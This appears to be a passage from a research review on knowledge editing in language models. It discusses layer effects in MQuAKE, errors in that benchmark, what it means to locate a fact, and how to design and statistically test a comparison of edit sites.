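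The layer-by-layer results at the start of this section show that how researchers group the questions also matters. When the edited fact was the first step, accuracy fell from 28.3% for edits at layer 5 to 3.3% at layer 20. When it was the second step, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0%, even though the model was much worse at answering a direct question about the edited fact after the layer 20 edit (28.1%, against 79.7% at layer 5). This fits the idea that the model looks up the second fact in later layers. The average of the two scores falls steadily from 16.1% to 6.7%, so it doesn't show that accuracy rose when the edited fact came second. Merging the two compositionality tests in RippleEdits into a single score could hide a similar difference.

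The paper also reports edits that write the same fact into several layers. With copies in six layers, accuracy on questions where the edited fact came second rose to 39.8%, but CounterFact's neighbour score fell to 17.0% and accuracy on the unedited first step fell to 50.1%. Some of the improvement may be false, because the correct final answer to these questions is the edit's new answer, such as "Rome". A model that gave that answer to almost everything would also get them right. A control question with the same wording but an unrelated subject would detect this.

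MQuAKE also contains errors. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that, in the commonly used set of 3,000 cases, edits from other cases made 998 of the expected answers wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, found the same number and showed that it depends on how many cases are edited together:

| Cases edited together | Edited cases with a wrong expected answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 |
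| 1,000 | 265 |
| 2,000 | 619 |
| 3,000 | 998 |

If a test includes unedited cases, edits can also contradict the facts those cases rely on. For example, one case makes Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while another relies on his original citizenship. With 100 edited cases, such conflicts affect 2,013 of the 3,000 cases, or 67%. In the part of MQuAKE based on real changes, they affect 76%. These higher figures don't apply to most published results, which score only the edited cases.

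Editing one case at a time and scoring only that case avoids both kinds of conflict. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) does this in its main experiments. But in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain, and editing one case at a time doesn't fix that. For example, one case is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its questions ask only about Mohler's own religion, which an edit to his employer shouldn't change. These errors affect every site, but they add noise and can reward the wrong behaviour, so a comparison of sites should use the corrected questions.

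### What it means to locate a fact

A better benchmark still can't settle the matter if the experiment tests the wrong claim. "The model stores this fact here" can mean at least three things:

- **Representational localization:** someone can read the fact from a small set of neurons or features, for example with a probe.
- **Causal localization:** changing the activity of a small set of components changes the model's answer.
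- **Editable localization:** changing a small part of the model's own weights replaces the fact, works on paraphrases and leaves other facts alone.

A probe might detect "Paris" in activations that the model never uses for its answer. Causal tracing and attribution graphs mainly provide evidence about what causes the answer, which doesn't guarantee that they show where to edit. Hase and colleagues found that tracing scores did not identify the best layer to edit.

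Only the third sense concerns the best place to change weights, and it requires comparing places. SCAN falls partly outside this definition because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A fair comparison of activation edits could still include SCAN, but comparing it with ROME would mix activation edits with weight edits.

### A matched comparison

A clean first experiment would use transcoder circuits only to choose a layer, then run ROME there. It would compare these choices:

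- the layer with the most influence in the transcoder circuit;
- the layer chosen by causal tracing;
- the layer chosen by LGA;
- several random layers;
- the best layer in trial edits on a separate set of facts.

The random layers should come from a similar range of depths. Otherwise, a method could look good just because it avoids the last few layers. The final choice shows what trial and error can achieve, and a circuit that can't beat it would be worth using only if it needed less computation. Choosing the best layer for each fact after seeing the results, as Datta and colleagues did, would add an upper limit.

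A second experiment could compare three sets of features within one layer: features from the circuit, the most active features, and random features that are active on the edit prompt. Each set would receive the same rank-one update. The sets should contain equal numbers of features and have the same limit on how far the edit can change the layer's output, because a few strongly active features can otherwise change it much more than the same number of weak ones.

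Every site needs the same number of tuning attempts, on facts that the final test doesn't use. The final test should use the same facts for every site, and the main results should include failed edits. Each edit should start from a fresh copy of the model.

A single pair of scores isn't enough to compare two edit sites, because stronger edits tend to work on more paraphrases but also leak more into other facts. If site A scores 80% on paraphrases and 70% on specificity, and site B scores 70% and 80%, it isn't clear which is better. If a stronger edit at B reaches 80% on paraphrases and still scores 75% on specificity, B is better at that level of paraphrase success. Testing each site at several strengths, for example by multiplying ROME's weight change by 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, would produce a curve for each site. Neighbouring subjects and other facts about the same subject should have separate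 curves, since an average could hide that one site leaks more into the former and the other more into the latter.

### Testing the difference fact by fact

Because researchers edit the same facts at every site, they can compare the results one fact at a time. Suppose they test 1,000 facts with one paraphrase each. Edits succeed at both sites for 700 facts, at neither site for 200, only at site A for 60, and only at site B for 40. The success rate is 76% at site A and 74% at site B, a gap of 2 percentage points.

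The 900 facts with the same result at both sites don't help to decide which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 100:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

This is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and gives a p-value of about 0.046. An exact version of the test gives 0.057, so the evidence is borderline. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would discard most of the information and give a p-value of about 0.30.

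The same 2-point gap could be much weaker evidence. If A alone succeeded on 160 facts and B alone on 140, the statistic would be only 400/300, or 1.3. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the two averages.

Detecting a gap this small also requires a large test. If the sites gave different results on 10% of facts, an experiment would need about 2,000 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference. Experiments with 16 or 100 facts can detect only much larger effects. Several paraphrases of one fact don't count as separate facts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers can average the paraphrase results for each fact, then resample whole facts to estimate the uncertainty.

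Five sites form ten pairs, so testing each pair on four scores gives 40 comparisons. If all the sites were equally good, about two of these would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance, such as paraphrase success for the circuit's layer against the best trial-and-error layer at equal specificity.
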